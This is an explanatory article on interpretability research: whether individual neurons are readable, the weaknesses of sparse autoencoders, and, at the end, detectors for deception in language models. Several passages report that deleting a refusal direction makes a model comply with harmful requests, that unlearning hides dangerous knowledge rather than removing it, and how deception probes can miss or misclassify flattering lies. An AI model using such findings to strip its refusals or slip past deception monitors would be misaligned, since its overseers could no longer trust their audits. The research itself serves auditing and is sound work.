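A single neuron is the most obvious part of a network to study. By 2023, most interpretability researchers had given up on neurons because so many seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata had helped build the case against neurons while at OpenAI, and later joined Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in large language models.

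### The case against neurons

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They could interpret almost no neurons in the network's last layer.

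One possible explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues later demonstrated this in toy networks, which could even compute absolute values for features that shared neurons. But they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Results for language models looked worse. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI team that included Cammarata had GPT-4 write explanations of GPT-2's neurons, then checked how well the explanations matched the neurons' behaviour. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation was at least 0.8 for more than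 1,000 neurons, but the match was poor for the vast majority. Cammarata says that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs only two features. A French text produces the activation (0.8, 0.6) and computer code produces (−0.6, 0.8). Each feature could have its own neuron, but both neurons respond to both features because the features don't line up with the neurons. A layer can represent the same features in different coordinates, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons to this freedom. Cammarata proposes instead that many of these neurons had a single function that nobody had recognised.

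### The vision examples re-examined

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects sharp V shapes that open outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, reports that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it. Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted these responses.

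Part of the problem was the researchers' tools. To see what a neuron detects, they used a program that adjusts an image to maximize the neuron's activation. The program kept producing dogs for the neurons in the car circuit because InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, according to a report for the technology site Leiphone (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). Using newer methods, including ablation, Cammarata's team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as the front of a car.

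Cammarata also reports that no later neuron reads the combination in which the network had seemed to store the car. This is stronger evidence against the old account than the new labels are, because storing the car this way would be useless if nothing could retrieve it. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

The network's design also contributed to the problem. Cammarata trained ConvNeXt, a newer design, at a similar size on the same images, and could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, its deep layers were still messy. The early researchers were right that those layers were hard to read, but they mistook this for a general fact about neural networks.

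He also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network to see what happens when neurons are scarce. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron should have ended up with several unrelated features. Instead, the neurons covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced separate detectors for curves at different angles. This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because features in the toy networks overlapped only when each one was rare, and curves are common in photographs. The main toy-network experiments, in turn, couldn't test for merging, because their features were independent and so there were no related ones to merge. When Elhage and colleagues did use correlated features, networks without enough room for every feature sometimes merged them, which fits Cammarata's account.

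### How a neuron for "iy" came to detect "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining overlap to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one thing also starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

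If superposition is right, concepts share a neuron merely because they don't interfere, so one concept is almost no help in predicting the others. Recursive generalization instead predicts that each concept is closely related to another one on the same neuron. But people can find a connection between almost any two things once they have seen them together. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* mentions two neurons in a later image classifier, ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clocks and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds are harder to explain. These neurons could be counterexamples to recursive generalization, or their concepts could share a feature that nobody has noticed yet.

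A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts which new texts will activate it. DeepTech深科技 reports a trial on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which an AI agent used existing descriptions to write texts that should activate each neuron and texts with a similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the similar texts.

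Cammarata's main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign separately as a *pole*. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

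### Predicting when neurons fire

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a *mixture of experts*, meaning its MLPs consist of many blocks, or experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 7.8 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

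The researchers then traced which earlier neurons make each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict what the neurons would do. That model could distinguish random text from passages in which a neuron fires with 95 per cent accuracy. Using the descriptions, it could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

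The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. For a neuron that fires only for Colorado, the description "American places" is too broad but still excludes most random passages. The trial with 200 neurons was harder because it used texts with similar meanings.

In a more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73 per cent of the loss that such a replacement could recover. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could recover 8, the predicted activations would recover about 5.8. The descriptions contain much of what matters about a neuron's strong activations, but they can't fully substitute for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some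 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

The OpenAI project had described neurons by the texts that made them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons write to the residual stream. This work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gives the revision support from outside Goodfire. A neuron's contribution is

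activation × w,

where w is a vector that stays fixed after training. Whatever makes the neuron fire, the later layers always receive the same vector, either scaled up or down or with its sign reversed.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

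They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So facts can be spread across a network and still be readable, which may help explain why researchers had trouble assigning facts to single layers.

Researchers in 2023 asked when a neuron fires, while these results describe what it does to the output. The "John" neuron still fires on unrelated inputs, so it is polysemantic by the old standard, even though it has one clear function by the new one. An auditor can use the new description to understand the neuron's effect, but still needs to know about the password cracker and the Gospel to predict when it will fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected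 neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword searches. They also found that most unlearning methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, as Deeb and Roger had found with other methods.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The figures for 2023 and 2026 seem to show enormous progress, but they measure different things:

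| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | Median neuron's interpretability score, out of 14 | 0 |
| OpenAI (2023) | Neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Accuracy in telling passages where a neuron fires from random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

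DeepTech深科技 warns against comparing the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures directly, because the models, tools and standards all differed. Applying the 2026 methods to the 2023 models would help separate these causes. The early figures reflected how well the tools of the time could explain the models of the time. They did not show that neurons are unreadable by nature, because a score of 0 meant only that the rater had no hypothesis. The neuron might have had no describable function, or nobody might have thought of the right description.

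The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says that including weaker activations tends to add related concepts. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for things such as other voyages and steam engines. When he looked more closely at some sets of neurons and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. He describes these samples as relatively small.

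A neuron that seems to respond to one concept could respond to others when it activates weakly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly linked to one concept consistently respond to others, and that each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths. If so, looking only at the strongest range would make a neuron that responds to several concepts seem to respond to one. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) grouped the texts that activated each neuron and found that many neurons had several distinct meanings. The best counterargument is that the model does almost as well without its weak activations, with a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. But that figure is an average, which could hide a few tokens for which those activations matter a great deal.

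Counting poles also makes the figure look better. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles, although it would be polysemantic by the usual definition. When Elhage and colleagues made features rarer in their toy networks, the first kind of superposition to appear was a pair of features in exactly opposite directions. Cammarata's count could include such pairs as clean poles rather than superposition.

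The sparsity result is weaker for the model as a whole. The 7.8 per cent figure excludes the *shared expert*, which the model uses for every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. With all the neurons ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss.

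They also applied that limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron in the largest model had a clear description, explaining how the model predicts one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researchers didn't test whether each neuron has a single function, but they plan to do that next. They credit the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and accurate.

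The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results come from, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Auditors would need such tests because the behaviour they are looking for may appear only on unusual inputs. They would also need to consider the neurons that nobody understands yet. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 3 per cent of poles not yet understood would be 60,000.

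Other researchers were divided about the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the 90 per cent, because someone could describe most neurons separately without knowing how they work together. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

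He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in its conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want replications by other groups, but it is not evidence that the measurements are wrong. Opinion is also unsettled, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text from the same month as the essay, still describes looking beyond individual neurons as the consensus.

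### Superposition in the residual stream

Most of this dispute is about neurons, but a network could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that this is typical of well-trained transformers close to full capacity. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

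She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also has a much greater need for compression. Finally, a method called VPD, which looks for separate components in a model's MLPs, found fewer active components than there are neurons, so the components would not need to share neurons.

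The need is greater in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all, and every neuron adds its own fixed vector to a stream of only 768 numbers. At most 768 vectors can all be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' vectors have to overlap. If most of the neurons write distinct concepts, the stream has to hold far more concepts than it has dimensions. Alternatively, many of the vectors may be combinations of a smaller set of concepts.

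*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early work on embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Like the residual stream, embeddings have no built-in units that correspond to neurons. The toy networks still show that superposition can happen, and Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1 doesn't rule it out in a language model's residual stream. Most probes read the residual stream, so even if neurons are as readable as he thinks, a probe for deception could still pick up the kind of interference that made a French falsehood look like computer code.

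## Sparse autoencoders: missing concepts and scores that random networks match

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the overlapping concepts a network may store in its residual stream, so that each can be read individually. They have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. An auditor could search an SAE's dictionary for an entry about deception and, if there is none or it never becomes active, report finding nothing. The value of that report depends on whether the dictionary covers what the model represents. Researchers usually support a dictionary with quality scores, but several of these scores are nearly as high when part of the SAE, or the whole network under study, is random.

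### What SAE training rewards

In full, the SAE described earlier computes strengths z for its dictionary entries from an activation h, then rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)  and  ĥ = b + Dz

Training adjusts E, c, b and D (whose columns are the entries, each of length 1) to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣz.

This formula has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that the solution that minimizes it has one entry per concept, but recovering the right concepts is a separate goal from the training objective, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

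A short calculation shows which concepts lose out. Suppose a concept appears on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, in a direction at right angles to everything else. Without an entry for it, the SAE loses a² each time it appears. With an entry at strength z, the SAE loses (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The difference, averaged over all tokens, is what the entry saves:

saving = p(a − λ/2)²  if a is more than λ/2, and otherwise zero.

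If λ is 1, including a concept with strength 0.4 doesn't reduce the training loss. The concept stays in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, so anyone who reads only the dictionary will miss it. Rare concepts can be left out too. Including one with strength 4 on one token in 100,000 reduces the average loss per token by 0.00012, while including one with strength 1 on one token in 100 reduces it by 0.0025, about 20 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the common concept, even though the rare one is stronger when it appears.

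The entry for a general concept can also stay inactive on some examples because a more specific entry covers them, which researchers call *absorption*. Suppose a model represents any falsehood with one direction and anything about prices with a perpendicular one, both with strength 1. For a false price, the SAE could use both entries, at a penalty of 2λ. Or it could learn a third entry halfway between them and use only that, at strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.4λ. If false prices are common enough to justify the extra entry, the "falsehood" entry will be active for every falsehood except those about prices. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive entry as evidence that the information is absent. They add that the encoder, which computes all the strengths in one step, may fail to find the best combination of entries even when the dictionary contains it.

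Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations built from known directions to measure how much SAEs miss. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. Some directions appeared once in 16 activations and others once in about 300,000. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 entries, enough for one per direction. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a *TopK* SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation, recovered 43 per cent.

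In this test, three of the four designs had a sensitivity below 10 per cent, and it was lower still for rare concepts. The test may be harder than working with real models, since nobody knows whether they pack 32 concepts into each dimension. Results also depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 entries and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

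An SAE's random starting weights also affect which concepts get an entry. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights. The SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two auditors with equally good SAEs for the same model could therefore disagree about whether the model has a given concept.

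### Refusal in web text and in conversations

In the refusal experiment mentioned earlier, Kissane and colleagues (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, 2024) already knew one direction that a good dictionary should contain, which auditors usually don't know. Arditi and colleagues had found that the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction", and that deleting it makes the model comply with harmful requests.

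The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from as few entries as possible. They needed more than 32 entries from the web-text SAE to do better than a single entry from the conversation SAE.

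That single entry was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. Kissane and colleagues deleted its direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful requests, and this prevented refusal slightly more often than deleting the refusal direction itself. The closest entry in the web-text SAE responded to harmful words such as "bomb", and deleting it was less effective. The general quality scores reflected little of this difference. On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance and the other SAE explained 81 per cent.

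Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an entry for them isn't worth the space. This fits the formula above, since moving from web text to conversations raises p for refusal. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

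The experiment used one small model, with one SAE for each type of text, so the difference may be larger or smaller in other models. The remedy also depended on knowing where refusals occur. To do the same for deception, auditors would need training text that makes the model deceive, and they may not know which text does that.

### Concepts wrongly credited to chat training

An SAE can also make a concept seem absent from one model and present in another. To study what chat training adds to a base model, researchers sometimes use a *crosscoder*, an SAE with a shared dictionary for both models. Each entry has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the entry seems to describe a concept that only the chat model has. Earlier researchers found many such entries and suggested that chat training had introduced these concepts.

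Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can produce this pattern by itself. For each entry, the original crosscoder's penalty is

λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

so the calculation for a single SAE applies to each model separately. Suppose that λ is 1 and that a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The cheapest solution represents it with strength 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The crosscoder then credits chat training with a concept that the base model already had.

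The penalty is also the same whether the two models share an entry for a concept or have one each, so the crosscoder can split a shared concept into a "chat-only" entry and a "base-only" one without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

They measured how often this happened by comparing how well each chat-only entry helped to reconstruct the base and chat models' activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 entries as chat-only, but most of them were substantially present in the base model too. A crosscoder that limits the number of active entries, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only entries included one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user.

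Minder and colleagues then added chat-only entries to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With the new crosscoder, the half of the entries that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, while the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original crosscoder, ranking entries by how specific they looked to the chat model did not help identify the ones that closed the gap.

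Even with the better crosscoder, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in predictions over full replies than the part it reconstructed. Someone who understood every entry would therefore still have missed at least as much about the chat model's behaviour as they had learned.

### Entries that switch off when the wording changes

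An entry is of little use to an auditor if it isn't reliably active when its concept is present. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this by rewording texts that activated an entry and checking whether the entry was still active. They call the share of reworded texts that still activated it "feature sensitivity". This differs from a detection rate because it leaves out original texts that contained the concept but didn't activate the entry.

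They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and varied k, the number of entries that can be active at once. Rare entries, meaning those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, became less reliable as k increased:

| Entries allowed at once (k) | Rare entries still active after rewording | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Rare entries become less reliable as k grows, even though a larger k leaves more places for them. The cutoff then falls among entries with almost equal scores, and a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, an entry that held the 128th and last place dropped to 155th after a rewording that kept the meaning. Entries closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, so choosing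 k for accurate reconstruction would have made rare entries less reliable.

The problem is smaller in some models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 92.9 per cent of rare entries stayed active even at k = 128. A new training method raised the figure for GPT-2 from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent on fresh texts, but didn't help in Gemma-2-9B. Some entries may respond to wording rather than meaning, in which case they ought to switch off. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a concept people would recognise is lost when an entry drops out. They also excluded from these averages any entry active on less than 0.5 per cent of inputs, and an entry for deception could easily be that rare.

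### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about ten false alarms on average.

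The equivalent in interpretability is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. According to *The Dead Salmons*, Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's answer. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Zhang and Bowman used an untrained LSTM to run the same check on probes. *The Dead Salmons* adds an example with a random version of BERT, in which some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations, but it wouldn't help when a random network gives results far above chance. In those cases, researchers have to compare the trained network with the random one directly.

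Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. For a sample of 100 entries per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each entry based on the text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge which marked words had activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks.

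In a random network, as in Zhang and Bowman's untrained one, activations still reflect which word the network is reading, so an SAE can learn an entry for a word such as "Tuesday", which is easy to describe and check. Such an entry is interpretable, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

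They also found that the trained and random networks differ in how widely an entry's activity is spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores did not reflect this difference because an entry for one word can score as well as an entry for an abstract idea.

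The result doesn't hold everywhere. Random networks scored lower in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure about chess positions from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned anything extra from trained models.

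### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions that were limited in what they could learn. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine what activates each dictionary entry, stayed random.

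They report that these versions nearly matched trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But these are the scores of whichever restricted version did best on each test. The full results for one type of SAE are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one entry | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
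| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the single entry that best predicts a property, such as the language of a text. The result depends on when entries are active, which the SAE with random directions learned in the normal way, so the random encoder is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5, which is about 62 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Part of the reason is that, with 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a property by chance, as in the dead salmon study.

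The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and the SAE with random directions scored only 0.55. Only the version whose directions could move matched the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in a space with 2,304 dimensions, such a direction has practically no chance of pointing straight at a given concept. But a turn of 37 degrees is enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept originally at right angles to it, and that may be enough for editing.

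"Match" is therefore too strong. Across several layers and models, the trained SAEs did significantly better than those with random parts in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three training runs of each kind. Still, a respectable score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's concepts, because an SAE with random parts can achieve much of the same score. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

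### Why false alarms matter for a report of absence

Finding structure in a random network is a false alarm, and false alarms also weaken a report that an SAE found nothing. Failing to find a concept is evidence of its absence only if that failure is more likely when the concept is absent than when it is present, and false alarms make it less likely when the concept is absent.

Suppose auditors search for an entry that looks like deception, and find one in 60 of 100 models that represent deception and in 60 of 100 random networks. They find nothing in 40 of each, so finding nothing shouldn't change their minds about whether a model represents deception. If they had instead found an entry in 95 of the 100 models that represent deception, finding nothing would be eight times as likely when the concept is absent as when it is present (40 in 100 against 5 in 100).

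Researchers rarely know the sensitivity of the search, that 95 per cent, for a real model. High interpretability or probing scores can't substitute for it if random networks and partly random SAEs can come close to the same scores.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and found that two should not be used. One of the two rated 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an artificial SAE that was perfect by construction, and at some settings both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. These findings offer some defence of SAEs, since an insensitive test may fail to show that a trained SAE is better than a random one even when it is.

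An easy test can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is, because an SAE could score almost perfectly and still lack good entries for many concepts. On artificial data, Chanin found that almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest probing task, while its match to the underlying features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

### Google DeepMind's results and the defence of SAEs

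Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and related work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

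*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the project, adds that the unfamiliar prompts were new jailbreaks and that the linear probes were almost perfect. The team had expected a detector built from a few interpretable entries to handle new jailbreaks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. The notes also report that entries that seem interpretable often fail to activate when their concept is present, which matters directly for reports that a concept is absent. A simple probe could read the harmful intent from the activations, so the information was there even when the SAE-based detector missed it.

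*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help in difficult conditions, such as when there is little labelled data or the labels contain errors. SAEs didn't consistently beat simple alternatives. They at first seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers got similar results without them. The researchers say SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

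Defenders of SAEs reply that these are the wrong tasks, because SAEs are mainly useful for revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for. One commenter on the team's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, argued that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for this. But the same commenter had hoped for more and called the results a negative update.

This is a reasonable defence of what SAEs find, but it doesn't support conclusions about what they don't find. Researchers can test an unexpected entry separately, as Kissane and colleagues did by deleting the refusal entry and watching the model comply. It then doesn't matter that the average entry is poor or that the dictionary has gaps. But discovery is useful because nobody has a list of the model's concepts, and without one nobody can tell how many the dictionary has missed.

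## Lie detectors and deception features that stay silent

Deception is what auditors would least like a dictionary of features to miss. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI argues that nobody can trust evaluations to show how a model is disposed to behave without a reliable way to detect deception. Researchers have therefore built detectors specifically for lies. The first problem is deciding which statements to label as lies. People can check whether a statement is true, but a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and nobody can look up what a model believes.

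### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded the model's activations on both. They then trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. The loss for one pair is

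(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could bring this term to zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy this formula as well as truth can. In one counterexample, they added a sentence to each film review saying either that Alice thinks the review is positive or that she thinks it is negative, chosen at random. The paired statements are "it is positive" and "it is negative", and Alice agrees with exactly one of them. A probe for agreement with Alice can therefore give every pair probabilities of 1 and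 0, for a loss of zero, even when she is wrong. When the researchers ran the search on these reviews, it tended to find Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. The original method removes the most obvious difference within each pair of statements, which is whether the answer is yes or no. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. If that difference is agreement with the user instead, an auditor's detector would classify a flattering lie as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have a related problem, because a model can also represent what a character it is simulating would believe.

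### A game that rewards lying

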